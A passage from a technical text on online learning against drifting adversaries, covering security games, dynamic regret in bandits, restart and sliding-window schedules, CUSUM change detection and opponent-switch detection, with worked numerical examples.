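All these bounds require a finite L, which the two-target game lacks at its boundary. When a = 1, the defender's best strategy, p = 0.5, lies exactly on that boundary, and she loses 0.5 a round. If a drifts to 1.02 while p stays at 0.5, attacking target 1 is worth 0.51 to the attacker and attacking target 2 is worth 0.5, so he switches to target 1 and her loss jumps to 5. She could have kept her loss at about 0.505 by raising p to about 0.505.

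When a changes by 0.02, she thus loses about 4.5 a round, so L would have to be at least 225. She loses nearly the same amount when a changes by 0.002, and L would then have to be about 2,250. Any rise above 1, however small, makes him switch, so no finite L is large enough. If a rises by 0.0001 a round over 1,000 rounds, a defender who keeps p = 0.5 loses nearly 4,500 more than she would by adjusting her coverage. Under the smooth bound with L = 1, the same drift would add at most 100 to her loss.

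Drift in the other direction hardly matters. If a falls to 0.98, the attacker still strikes target 2 and the defender still loses 0.5, while the best coverage would now lose 0.495. A defender therefore needs to know which way the parameters are moving as well as how fast. Even a strict limit on v helps her little if they are drifting towards the boundary.

The defender's choice of p = 0.5 results from optimisation, not bad luck. Chen and colleagues show that at least one best fixed strategy lies at a corner of a best-response region. At such a corner, other responses may be just as good for the attackers, and a slight drift can break the tie against the defender. The strategy that looks best under the estimated parameters may therefore be among the most fragile when those parameters change.

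Gradual drift can also cause a sudden jump in losses after a long stable period. Suppose a starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.0002 per round, and the defender covers target 1 half the time. For 500 rounds the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender loses 0.5 per round. Once a passes 1, the attacker switches to target 1 and she loses 5 per round, although a is still rising at the same rate. Her extra coverage at the start delays the switch but does not prevent it.

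### Attackers who respond probabilistically

The jump disappears if the attacker's behaviour changes gradually with his payoffs, as it does under quantal response. In the two-target game, he then strikes target 1 with probability

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(a(1 − p) − p)))

The expression a(1 − p) − p is his expected gain from target 1 minus his expected gain from target 2, and λ sets how strongly he favours the better target. The defender's expected loss is 10(1 − p)q + p(1 − q), which changes smoothly with a for any finite λ.

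In the table, the defender chooses the coverage that minimises this loss when a = 1 and keeps it when a drifts to 1.02.

| λ | Coverage chosen at a = 1 | Loss at a = 1 | Loss at a = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.701 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| 100 | 0.534 | 0.539 | 0.546 |
| 1,000 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 3.59 |
| Best response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

With λ = 10, the drift that multiplied her loss by ten now adds less than half a percent. She also covers target 1 much more heavily from the start, because an imprecise attacker sometimes strikes it even when target 2 is better for him. This raises her loss before any drift from 0.5 to 0.741. With λ = 1,000, the attacker's response is still smooth, but the same drift multiplies her loss by about seven.

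L increases in proportion to λ. In this game, the loss changes with a at a rate of at most 2.5λ, so L can be set at 25 when λ = 10 and at 2,500 when λ = 1,000. These values hold for every possible coverage, including very poor ones, but the loss at a well-chosen coverage can change much more slowly.

With more targets, the quantal response formula is a softmax function, which converts a list of payoffs into probabilities. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) proves that the probabilities move by at most λ times the change in the payoffs, with both measured in Euclidean distance. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) lowers this limit to λ/2. To obtain L, a defender would combine this limit with how much the drifting parameters change the attacker's payoffs and how much she loses at each target.

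This smoothness is only as reliable as the behavioural model, and λ can drift too. If the defender's strategy relies on the attacker pursuing his own interests precisely, he can do more damage when he becomes less precise. Suppose she chooses a coverage of 0.534 because she has estimated λ at 100, and his λ then falls to 10. He now strikes target 1 about a third of the time, and her loss rises from 0.539 to 1.93. The best coverage for the new λ would give a loss of 0.741.

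### When the attacker's progress accumulates

So far, the loss in each round has been separate from the losses in other rounds. In a network attack, the intruder may keep every machine he captures, so small failures of defence add up. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) studies how such an attack develops while the defender learns to recognise it. The attacker wins if he makes k steps of progress, such as capturing k machines, within T moves. A move that the defender doesn't block brings one step of progress with probability p. This p is unrelated to the p in the two-target game, which was the coverage of target 1.

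The defender collects samples of the attack as it proceeds. After l samples, she detects and blocks a move with probability f(l). Her learning stagnates if the undetected share, 1 − f(l), never falls below some constant τ greater than zero. Valizadeh and van Dijk prove that the attacker then wins with probability at least

1 − k(1 − τp)^(T/k)

Whatever has happened before, the attacker makes progress on each move with probability at least τp. If we divide the T moves into k blocks of T/k moves each, the chance that he makes no progress in a given block is at most (1 − τp)^(T/k). The chance that this happens in at least one block is therefore at most k(1 − τp)^(T/k). Otherwise, he advances at least one step in every block and so completes his k steps.

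For example, an attacker might need k = 5 machines, succeed with half of his unblocked moves (p = 0.5), and have T = 500 moves against a defender who always misses at least a tenth of them (τ = 0.1). Each move then brings progress with probability at least 0.05, and each of the five blocks has 100 moves. The chance of no progress in a given block is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.0059, so he wins with probability at least 1 − 5 × 0.0059, or about 0.97. The actual probability is higher, because he can expect at least 25 successful moves and the chance of fewer than five is below one in a million.

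The result requires p to be the same at every step or to be the lowest success rate at any step. Valizadeh and van Dijk set p to the highest rate, which makes sense for an upper bound on what the attacker can achieve but could overstate a guaranteed chance of winning. The difference matters if each captured machine makes the next one harder to find. The model also assumes that the attacker never loses ground and keeps attacking until he wins or his budget runs out.

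A defender who trains a detector and then stops updating it has stagnant learning in this sense, unless the detector already catches everything. Better training before deployment only delays the attacker. If she stops training when the detector misses 1% of moves instead of 10%, the attacker needs about 5,100 moves instead of 500 for the same guarantee of 0.97.

Continued learning can contain the adversary if it is fast enough. Valizadeh and van Dijk show that when the undetected share falls at least as fast as a small enough constant divided by (l + 2)², his chance of winning shrinks exponentially as k increases and grows only polynomially with his budget, provided the budget isn't itself exponential in k. But if the defender can't block anything until she has collected a certain number of samples, he is likely to make on the order of that many steps in the meantime.

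The model doesn't require the attacker to change his methods, and f(l) depends only on how many samples the defender has. So even without drift, if the defender stops learning, that is enough to let the attacker win eventually. If the attacker changes his software, a detector that missed 1% of his moves at deployment may later miss 10%. At that rate, another 500 moves give him at least a 97% chance of capturing five more machines.

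## Relearning on a schedule and learning without pause

A player who expects the adversary to drift can repeat learn-then-deploy in cycles of H rounds. She studies him for n rounds, plays the resulting strategy for the remaining H − n, then discards her data and starts again. Only drift within a cycle can then make her strategy out of date, but she has to spend n rounds learning in every cycle.

### How often to relearn

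One cycle is a learn-then-deploy game of H rounds, so the earlier bound applies with H in place of T. With the best learning phase, n = (LcH)^(2/3), a cycle costs at most 3(LcH)^(2/3) + LvH². Dividing by H gives

Average loss per round ≤ 3(Lc)^(2/3) × H^(−1/3) + LvH

The first term falls as cycles get longer, because the player spends a smaller share of her time learning and learns more accurately. The second rises because she holds each strategy for longer. Their sum is smallest when H = (Lc)^(1/2) × (Lv)^(−3/4). With this H, her loss over the whole game is at most 4(Lc)^(1/2) × (LV)^(1/4) × T^(3/4), where V = vT is the total drift.

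Suppose the game lasts a million rounds, L = c = 1, and the parameters move by at most 0.000001 per round, or 1 in total. The player should learn for 1,000 rounds in every 31,600, and she then loses at most about 0.13 a round on average. If she learned only once, the bound would exceed 1 a round, which is no guarantee because she can never lose more than 1 a round. The table shows how the schedule changes with the speed of drift.

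| Drift per round (v) | Cycle length | Rounds spent learning | Bound on average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 0.000001 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.40 |

At the slowest drift speed, one cycle fills the whole game, so ordinary learn-then-deploy is the best schedule of this kind. When drift is 16 times as fast, the bound doubles and the best cycle is an eighth as long. When v is above 1/256, the bound exceeds 1, so no schedule of this kind has a guarantee.

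The player rarely knows v exactly, and underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. If the true v is 16 times her estimate, her cycles are eight times too long and her bound is about 2.4 times what the right length would give. If the true v is a sixteenth of her estimate, her bound is only about 1.5 times what the right length would give.

If drift can come in bursts, she may only be able to bound its total, V. A jump just after a learning phase harms her for the rest of that cycle, and the drift term over the whole game is at most 2LVH. In the million-round example, she should shorten her cycles to about 18,800 rounds, and the bound rises to 0.15 a round.

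These bounds still need a finite L, even when the defender relearns. Suppose that a in the two-target game starts at 1 and rises by 0.0001 a round, and the defender measures it exactly every 1,000 rounds. Choosing the best coverage for the measured value puts her on the boundary each time. The attacker switches to target 1 in the next round, and the defender loses about 5 a round for the rest of the first cycle. She can avoid this by choosing the coverage that would be right if a were 0.1 higher, since a can't rise by more than that before the next measurement. The attacker then stays at target 2, and the defender loses at most about 0.024 a round more than with the best coverage.

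### Updating in every round

If data arrive at the same rate whatever the player does, as with full-information feedback, she has no need for separate learning rounds. She can update her estimate after every round and restart every H rounds to get rid of old data. In round t after a restart, her data are about t/2 rounds old on average, so noise and drift together put her estimate off by at most about c/√t + vt/2. She loses at most 2L times this error in that round. Averaged over a block of H rounds, her loss is at most about

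4Lc/√H + LvH/2

The best block length is H = (4c/v)^(2/3), which makes the total loss proportional to V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). In the million-round example, she restarts every 25,200 rounds and loses at most 0.038 per round, less than a third of the bound for learn-then-hold cycles.

Restarts leave her with almost no data at the start of each block. A sliding window avoids this by always using the most recent W observations. Noise puts the estimate off by c/√W, and the data are W/2 rounds old on average, so her loss per round is at most about 2Lc/√W + LvW. In the example, this bound is smallest with a window of 10,000 rounds, where it is 0.030.

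Under discounting, she uses all her data but gives each observation a weight that shrinks by a constant factor every round. A factor of 0.9998 is best in the example. An observation from 5,000 rounds ago has 37% of the weight of a new one. The average age of the data is 5,000 rounds, the same as with the window. If the observations are independent and equally noisy, the bound is again 0.030.

| Method in the million-round example | Bound on average loss per round |
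|---|---|
| Learn once, then deploy | above 1 |
| Learn for 1,000 rounds in every 31,600 | 0.126 |
| Update every round, restart every 25,200 rounds | 0.038 |
| Update every round, using the last 10,000 observations | 0.030 |
| Update every round, discounting by 0.9998 | 0.030 |

Most of the difference between 0.126 and 0.030 comes from setting rounds aside for learning and from the small amount of data those rounds provide. Keeping a strategy fixed between updates adds much less loss. If the player uses the 10,000-round window but recomputes her strategy only every H rounds, the strategy is H/2 rounds out of date on average, which adds about LvH to her loss per round. Recomputing every 1,000 rounds raises the bound from 0.030 to 0.031.

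If she also incurs a cost s each time she changes strategy, updating every H rounds adds s/H + LvH a round for switching and delay together, which is smallest at H = √(s/(Lv)). With s = 10, the best interval is about 3,160 rounds, which adds about 0.006 a round. So a park authority whose ordinary patrols produce useful data can keep each patrol schedule for a long time, provided it continues to collect data and uses them at the next revision.

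### The least loss under bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, the player has to explore to notice that another option has improved. Besbes and colleagues study K options with rewards between 0 and 1, whose average rewards can change over T rounds within a variation budget V of at least 1/K. They prove that every learner has worst-case dynamic regret of at least the order of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

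The proof divides the game's T rounds into batches of b rounds. In each batch, one option chosen at random has an average reward of 1/2 + ε, and the others have an average of 1/2. The choice is made afresh for each batch, so data from earlier batches are useless. If ε is about 1/√b, the player can't reliably identify the better option before the batch ends, so she loses about √b per batch and T/√b in total. Shorter batches would increase her total loss, but they use up the variation budget V faster, since each of the T/b batches can use about 1/√b. The shortest batches that fit within V last about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, which makes her total loss about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

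For two options, a million rounds and V = 1, the construction has batches of about 12,600 rounds and gives the better option an advantage of 0.0126. Suppose the player tries each option 6,300 times in a batch. If each reward is 0 or 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.009, so she would often pick the wrong option even after using the whole batch to compare them.

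Besbes and colleagues also give an algorithm, Rexp3, that achieves this rate up to a factor that grows slowly with K. It restarts Exp3, an older bandit algorithm, at regular intervals by resetting every option's weight to 1. In each round, the player usually picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, but with a small probability γ she picks one uniformly at random. She then divides the reward by the probability of picking that option. This makes up for how seldom she tries some options, so her estimates of all the rewards are correct on average. If the adjusted reward is X, she multiplies the option's weight by exp(γX/K) and leaves the other weights alone.

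The block length is (K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), rounded up. In the example with two options, she restarts about every 11,150 rounds and picks at random in 0.85% of rounds. Within a block of b rounds, Exp3 has static regret of order √b. Drift adds at most 2b times the variation within the block, as in the earlier bound for a whole game. The total over all blocks is of order T/√b + bV, and the block length above balances these two terms.

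In simulations, Besbes and colleagues ran Rexp3 on two options whose average rewards followed opposite sine waves, and averaged 20,000 runs for each setting. With V fixed at 3 and games of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. Regret grew faster with more drift. When V grew in proportion to √T, the exponent was 0.92, compared with a prediction of 0.83. The measured exponent was above the predicted one in all ten settings, but the theorem limits growth only in the long run, and these games may have been too short to show the exact rate.

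### Why noise makes tracking harder

Zhang shows that when observations contain no noise, learn-then-hold cycles need not be worse than the best continuous method, despite the gap between their V^(1/4) × T^(3/4) and the lower bound of V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The player first tries all K options once and permanently discards any whose reward is more than 2V below the highest. Since no option can move by more than V, the discarded ones can never become best. She then divides the rest of the game into intervals, and in each one she tries every remaining option once and holds the one that looked best until the interval ends.

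With ten options, a million rounds and V = 1, the intervals last about 2,240 rounds, and Zhang's total loss is at most about 9,000, or 0.009 a round. With V = 0.01, the bound is about 190. It would be about 910 if she kept testing all ten options, because she loses more by testing poor options than by testing ones nearly as good as the best. No algorithm can achieve a slower growth in loss than this schedule, whose loss is of order √(KVT) for V of at least 1 and V√(KT) for smaller V, plus an initial loss of order K.

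Noise adds a term of order (KQVT)^(1/3), where Q is an upper bound on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest reward variance among the options. If rewards stay equally noisy, Q grows in proportion to T and the term grows as V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), the rate in the lower bound of Besbes and colleagues. A defender who can measure the adversary's situation precisely in one round therefore loses little by learning and holding. She loses more if each measurement takes hundreds of rounds, because the adversary can move while she is averaging.

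### When the player doesn't know the drift

The best cycle, block or window length depends on V, which the player usually doesn't know in advance. A method called bandit-over-bandit treats the choice of length as another bandit problem. The player lists candidate window lengths and divides the game into long blocks. For each block, an outer algorithm picks a window length from the list, observes the block's total reward, and makes successful lengths more likely in later blocks.

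This extra layer of learning can increase the regret bound. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* that earlier bandit-over-bandit guarantees added a term of order T^(3/4) to the usual V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the added term is larger unless V exceeds T^(1/4), which is about 32 in a million-round game. With V = 1 in that game, the added term is about 31,600, compared with 10,000 for the usual term.

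Some methods avoid this drawback. Wei and Luo's 2021 framework, as described by Hu and colleagues, runs on top of an existing learning algorithm and achieves near-optimal dynamic regret without advance knowledge of the drift. Auer, Gajane and Ortner's 2019 algorithm handles an unknown number of changes by restarting when it detects one, rather than on a schedule.

Even so, a player who doesn't know the budget can't always match one who does. In Zhang's noise-free game with one hidden improvement that leaves a gap of g, suppose there are m other options and the player is willing to lose at most r on checking if nothing changes. If a change does occur, the smallest worst-case loss she can guarantee is of order g√(mT) + g²mT/(r + gm), capped at order gT. More checking reduces this loss until r reaches about g√(mT), after which the rate stops improving. A player who knows that nothing will change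 can skip the checks, so any single policy must sometimes lose at least on the order of (T/K)^(1/4) times as much as a policy designed for the true budget.

### Changing options and changing prices

The main result of Hu and colleagues concerns games in which the available actions also change. They study linear bandits, where each action has a list of features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. In their setting, the weights are unknown and drift. For example, an advertising site might have different advertisements available for each visitor while visitors' tastes change. The best available action can then differ from round to round even if the weights stay the same, so comparing the learner with one fixed action per block no longer works.

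Hu and colleagues instead compare her with a player who uses the weights from the start of the block and picks the best available action in each round. Drift within the block makes those weights slightly wrong, and they treat this as model error. They run several copies of a learning algorithm, each tuned to a different level of model error, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. If the total movement of the weights is P, the regret is of order T^(2/3) × P^(1/3) up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(3/4) × P^(1/4) for earlier restart and discounting methods in this setting. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows an upper bound on P and that her actions don't affect the weights, although the set of available actions may depend on past play.

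*Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies restarts to the problem of a seller who posts one price per period and sees only the revenue it brings. To find out whether to raise or lower her price x, she randomly adds or subtracts a small amount h. She then divides the revenue by h if she added it, or by −h if she subtracted it. On average, this gives the slope of revenue between x − h and x + h, so she can estimate the slope from a single period. She raises x if the estimate is positive, lowers it if the estimate is negative, and periodically restarts. If she doesn't know how fast the market is changing, an outer algorithm learns which restart schedule to use.

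The method assumes revenue is a smooth, concave function of price, so its slope never increases as the price rises. The seller can then follow the slope to the best price. The two-target game doesn't meet this condition. A defender who followed the slope of her payoff would move towards a coverage of 0.5 from either side, but each time she went slightly below it, her loss would jump to about 5. Yang and colleagues also assume the seller's prices don't affect how the market changes, which excludes customers who learn to wait for discounts and competitors who react to her prices.

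### A security game with varying attack capacity

Chen and colleagues study learning without pause in a Stackelberg security game. In each round, up to C attackers arrive, each belonging to one of K types and striking between 1 and F targets. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets they strike can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. The defender and the attackers know each other's payoffs, so the defender only has to learn which attackers come and how many targets they strike. Full-information feedback reveals both after each round.

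Personnat and colleagues showed that always playing the strategy that would have done best so far gives regret of about √T when follower types arrive at random. Chen and colleagues construct a sequence on which the same rule's regret grows in proportion to T.

Their example has two targets and one attacker, who gains 1/2 from an uncovered target 1, 1 from an uncovered target 2, and nothing from a covered target. The defender loses 1/4 when he strikes an uncovered target. She gains 1/4 when he strikes a covered target 1, and 1 when he strikes a covered target 2. Only two strategies matter, and their expected payoffs depend on how many targets he strikes.

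| Defender's strategy | Payoff if he strikes one target | Payoff if he strikes both |
|---|---|---|
| A: always cover target 2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| B: cover target 1 a third of the time and target 2 otherwise | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The attacker follows a cycle of 13 rounds. He strikes one target in rounds 2, 6 and 10, and both targets in the other ten rounds. Over a full cycle, A and B each earn exactly 6.75.

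After round 1, strategy A is ahead by 1/4, so the defender plays it in round 2. The attacker then strikes only one target, and the defender earns 5/6 less than she would have with B. B now looks better, so she plays it for the next three rounds, but the attacker strikes both targets in those rounds, and A would have earned her 1/4 more each time. By round 6, A is narrowly ahead again, just as the attacker goes back to striking one target. The same thing happens around round 10, and the two strategies are tied at the end of the cycle. The defender picks the worse strategy in every round except the first.

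She earns at most 4.5 per cycle, so her static regret is at least 2.25 per cycle, or about 0.17 a round. This rate doesn't fall, however much data she collects. The attacker doesn't need to observe her, because his cycle is the same whatever she does. She could avoid this loss by playing either A or B throughout, so frequent updating can be worse than holding a fixed strategy.

### Randomising the updates

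Chen and colleagues repair the rule by adding a small random amount to each recorded frequency before the defender computes her next strategy. In round t, the amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/(δ√t), where δ is a tuning constant. With their choice of δ for this game, the random amount in round 10,000 equals up to about 115 extra attackers in each tally. A's lead over B never exceeds 1/4, so the random amounts determine her choice almost entirely. She therefore plays A with nearly the same probability in every round of a cycle. Since A and B earn the same over the cycle, she averages close to 6.75.

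In general, her expected static regret is at most 4CF√(K(F + 1)T). For the 13-round example, this bound is about 13,900 over a million rounds, while the rule without random amounts has regret of at least 173,000. The attackers may react to her past strategies, but they can't know her current random draw before choosing who will attack.

The defender must solve a new optimisation problem in every round. Chen and colleagues write it as a mixed-integer linear program, with continuous quantities, such as coverage, and yes-or-no choices, such as whether an attacker strikes a given target. With nine targets, three types and a capacity of up to two targets, a standard solver took 0.41 seconds on average, while checking every possible pattern of attacks took about 596 seconds. At least at that size, computing time does not prevent a park authority from updating daily.

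They also give an algorithm for bandit feedback, where the defender sees only how many attacks each target received. She chooses from a finite list of candidate strategies, the corners of the best-response regions. Each candidate's payoff is a known combination of the payoffs of at most KF basic strategies, so she can use one candidate's payoff to learn about the others, even if she can't tell which attackers were responsible. She occasionally plays the basic strategies to keep her estimates reliable, and updates after every round. Her regret again grows as √T, as long as the sequence of attackers doesn't depend on her play.

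No algorithm can improve on this growth rate, even with full-information feedback. The proof uses a game in which a coin flip decides each round whether all C attackers strike one target or two. The defender can't predict the flips, but over T rounds one outcome typically comes up more often than the other by order √T, and a strategy chosen in hindsight can exploit that difference. Her expected regret is therefore at least C√T/(4√3). For one attacker and a million rounds, this is about 144, roughly a hundredth of the full-information upper bound, so the two bounds grow at the same rate but leave a wide range for the actual regret.

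### Low static regret without tracking

Chen and colleagues' bounds all concern static regret, so they don't show that the defender keeps up with changes in the attackers. In the 13-round cycle, a defender who knew the attacker's capacity in advance would play B in three rounds and A in the other ten. She would earn 9.25 per cycle, compared with 6.75 for the best fixed strategy. A learner with zero static regret would still have dynamic regret of 2.5 per cycle, or 0.19 per round. Adding random amounts to the tallies removes the loss relative to a fixed strategy but doesn't let her anticipate the attacker's next move.

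Their experiment with bandit feedback doesn't test tracking either, because the same strategy stayed best even though the mix of attackers changed every 250 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the algorithm's average regret was about 1,000, and by round 2,500 it chose the best strategy with probability 0.976. This shows that it can find one good strategy while the attackers vary.

Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, explain why it is difficult to keep static and dynamic regret low at once. Suppose a game of T rounds is divided into S stretches, and losses stay constant within each stretch. To minimise dynamic regret, the learner needs to explore at a rate of about √(S/T) so that she quickly notices when a neglected option has improved, but minimising static regret normally limits her to a rate of about 1/√T. With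 a million rounds and S = 100, these rates are 1% and 0.1%.

If the adversary's changes don't depend on her play and her observations contain no noise, she can achieve both. When extra exploration finds an improved option, she uses it and does better than the fixed strategy that serves as the static benchmark. That gain makes up for what she loses by exploring. When no neglected option improves, she doesn't need the extra exploration. Qian and Wei give an algorithm that learns how to divide its time between more and less exploration, though it needs to know S.

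An adversary who watches the learner can prevent this. In Qian and Wei's counterexample, one option always loses 1/2, while the other usually loses 1 but sometimes loses 0 for a while. The adversary lowers the second option's loss to 0 when she is least likely to check it, and raises it back to 1 as soon as she finds out. Her checks add to her losses, but she never gets to use what she discovers. Qian and Wei prove that the product of her static and dynamic regret must then be at least of order ST. In the example with S = 100, keeping static regret near 1,000 means that dynamic regret is on the order of 100,000, compared with about 10,000 for a learner who aims only at low dynamic regret. Poachers who abandon a site as soon as rangers discover it would put a planner in the same position.

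## Detecting drift while a fixed strategy is in use

A player who relearns on a schedule loses some payoff to a learning phase in every cycle, even if the adversary hasn't changed. She can avoid most of that loss by holding her strategy fixed, monitoring the results, and relearning only when a statistical test raises an alarm. However, after a change she keeps playing an outdated strategy until the alarm, and the test can't detect a change that doesn't affect her data.

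### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from each round that a change has occurred. Suppose attacks succeed in 10% of rounds under the defender's current strategy, and she wants an alarm if the rate rises to 20%.

After each round, she computes a score, the natural logarithm of the result's probability at 20% divided by its probability at 10%. A successful attack is twice as probable at 20%, so it scores ln 2, or 0.693. A round without one has a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, so it scores ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. She adds the score to a running total, resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, and a later rise in attacks would have to cancel it before she raised the alarm.

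While the rate stays at 10%, the score averages −0.037, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 20%, it averages 0.0444 and the total climbs. If she sets the threshold at ln(10,000), or 9.21, an alarm requires a run of results at least 10,000 times as probable at 20% as at 10%. When nothing has changed, a run starting in any given round has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that ratio, so false alarms are at least 10,000 rounds apart on average. After a real change, the alarm takes about 207 rounds (9.21/0.0444).

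Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 52 rounds to the delay. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no test can do substantially better on both false alarms and delay. The threshold of 9.21 is higher than necessary. A closer approximation puts the gap between false alarms above 300,000 rounds. A threshold of about 5.7 would give one false alarm per 10,000 rounds and cut the delay to about 110 rounds.

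Small changes take much longer to detect. In the table, each test is designed for the rate shown and uses the threshold of 9.21.

| Success rate after the change | Delay in rounds | Extra successful attacks before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 12 |
| 20% | 207 | 21 |
| 15% | 753 | 38 |
| 12% | 4,380 | 88 |

The defender loses more in total to a small change than to a large one, because halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the delay before the alarm. She also must choose in advance what size of change to look for. With a test designed for 20%, the score still averages below zero at 12%, and the alarm takes more than 10,000 rounds.

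An alarm works best when changes are rare, large and abrupt. If the rate jumps to 20% once in 10,000 rounds, a defender who relearns every 1,000 rounds responds about 500 rounds late on average and relearns ten times. With the test, she responds about 207 rounds late and relearns at most about twice, once for the change and once for a false alarm. Gradual drift takes away much of this advantage because the early changes are too small to detect quickly.

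### Changes that leave no trace

A fixed strategy produces data only about how the adversary responds to that strategy. Suppose the defender in the two-target game covers target 1 with probability 0.6, so the attacker strikes target 2 as long as a is below 1.5. If a falls from 1 to 0.5, he still strikes target 2 in every round and she still loses 0.6 a round. Covering target 1 a third of the time would now cut her loss to 1/3, but her data are the same as before, so no test can detect the change, however long she waits.

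If a rises past 1.5 instead, he switches to target 1, her expected loss jumps to 4, and she notices within a few rounds. Monitoring therefore alerts her when her strategy gets worse but not when another strategy becomes better. It also gives no early warning, because the data stay the same as a climbs from 1 to 1.49, even though her margin of safety almost disappears.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe MDP-CL, an algorithm with this weakness. The player starts with random actions and fits a Markov decision process, a model of how the opponent's behaviour depends on the current situation, such as both players' last moves. She then plays the best policy against that model while fitting a second model to newer data. At regular intervals she compares the two models and starts again if they differ too much. *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues,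 2016) reports that MDP-CL misses some switches because the player doesn't explore to detect them.

One of their test games is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. If the opponent copies the player's previous move, she does best in a long game by cooperating, which earns her 3 a round. Suppose the opponent then switches to cooperating unconditionally. The player could now earn 4 a round by defecting, but as long as she cooperates, she sees no difference in his play.

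### Exploring to detect a switch

She can find out by defecting once. If he still copies her, she earns 4 in that round and 0 in the next, when she cooperates again, which is 2 less than she would have earned by cooperating in both. If he now cooperates whatever she does, she can earn 1 more in every later round by defecting.

Suppose he makes this switch at a random time in a game of 10,000 rounds, and she tests him every m rounds. She loses at most 20,000/m in total from the tests, and she discovers the switch about m/2 rounds late, losing another m/2. The best interval is 200 rounds, for a total loss of at most about 200. If she never tests him, she loses 5,000 on average.

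Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this kind of testing drift exploration. They warn against doing it at random, because in a game of opposed interests any departure from the best strategy lowers the player's payoff, and because an exploratory action can provoke the opponent to change strategy. If the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a single test would lower the player's payoff by 2 a round for the rest of the game.

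Their algorithm, R-max#, chooses its tests more selectively. It extends R-max, in which the player assumes that any action she has tried too few times in a given situation brings the highest possible reward, which gives her a reason to try it. Under R-max#, she returns to that assumption for actions she hasn't tried for a long time. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues prove that she then detects a switch and learns a new model from a finite number of observations.

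Tests also differ in what they monitor. The DriftER algorithm, from *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017), tracks how often the player's model of the opponent predicts wrongly and relearns when the error rate rises. It detects switches with high probability but assumes that the opponent stays the same while it fits the model. BPR+, which reuses responses learned against earlier opponents, monitors rewards instead. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) criticises this choice because sudden switches are hard to detect in tasks without regular rewards.

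*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) separates testing from learning. At regular intervals, the player chooses actions at random for an episode and uses the results only to test for change. If she detects a shift in the average reward or the consequences of any action, she discards her data and relearns. She needs these episodes because a good learner rarely tries inferior actions, so ordinary play provides little data about them. With N abrupt changes in T episodes, regret grows as √(NT) up to logarithmic factors, provided the changes are far enough apart and she can reach the situations where they occur.

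Gerogiannis and colleagues also challenge Wei and Luo's 2021 framework, which restarts a learning algorithm whenever its tests raise an alarm. They calculate that, in problems with a finite number of states and actions, those tests couldn't raise an alarm before about 10^19 episodes. They also report an error in the proof of the framework's regret bound that they believe can't be repaired.

### Why low regret in a stable world is risky

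With bandit feedback, a player who rarely tests her alternatives does well while the environment is stable but badly after some changes. The following argument gives a lower bound on her loss after such changes.

Suppose option 1 is better than option 2 by Δ per round, and a learner's expected regret over T rounds is R if nothing changes. She loses Δ each time she tries option 2, so she tries it R/Δ times on average. If we divide the T rounds into 2R/Δ blocks of ΔT/(2R) rounds each, then in at least one block the expected number of times she tries option 2 is at most 1/2. The probability that she never tries it in that block is therefore at least 1/2.

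Now suppose option 2 becomes better than option 1 by g at the start of that block. Until she tries it, her data are the same as in the stable world. With a probability of at least 1/2, she therefore misses the improvement for the whole block, which gives

Expected loss after the change ≥ gΔT/(4R)

Garivier and Moulines proved a bound of this form in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008). If a policy's regret grows only as log T when the environment is stable, its regret after some change must grow at least as fast as T/log T.

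Suppose the gap Δ is 0.5 both before and after the change, and the game lasts T = 1,000,000 rounds. A learner that achieves the best long-run rate for an unchanging world, 2(log T)/Δ, has a regret of about 55 if nothing changes, but it must lose at least about 1,130 after the worst-timed change. No learner can keep both losses below 250.

A player who commits after an initial learning phase is worse off, because she loses g in every round after option 2 improves. Full-information feedback removes the trade-off.

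### Detection with censored data

Some strategies give a player more information than others, and she can consider this when choosing her ordinary actions. In the newsvendor problem, a shop manager decides how much of a perishable product to stock each day. Each unsold item costs her one amount and each unmet request costs her another. If she sells out, her records are censored, meaning they show only that demand was at least as high as her stock. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Restart*, study how she can detect changes in demand without knowing their size in advance.

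If a seller could see all demand, she would choose the stock level that would have done best since her last restart. Each day she would compare the distribution of demand over recent days with the distribution since the restart, trying every possible starting day for the recent period. If the share of days with demand below some level differed between the two periods by more than chance could explain, she would discard her data and restart.

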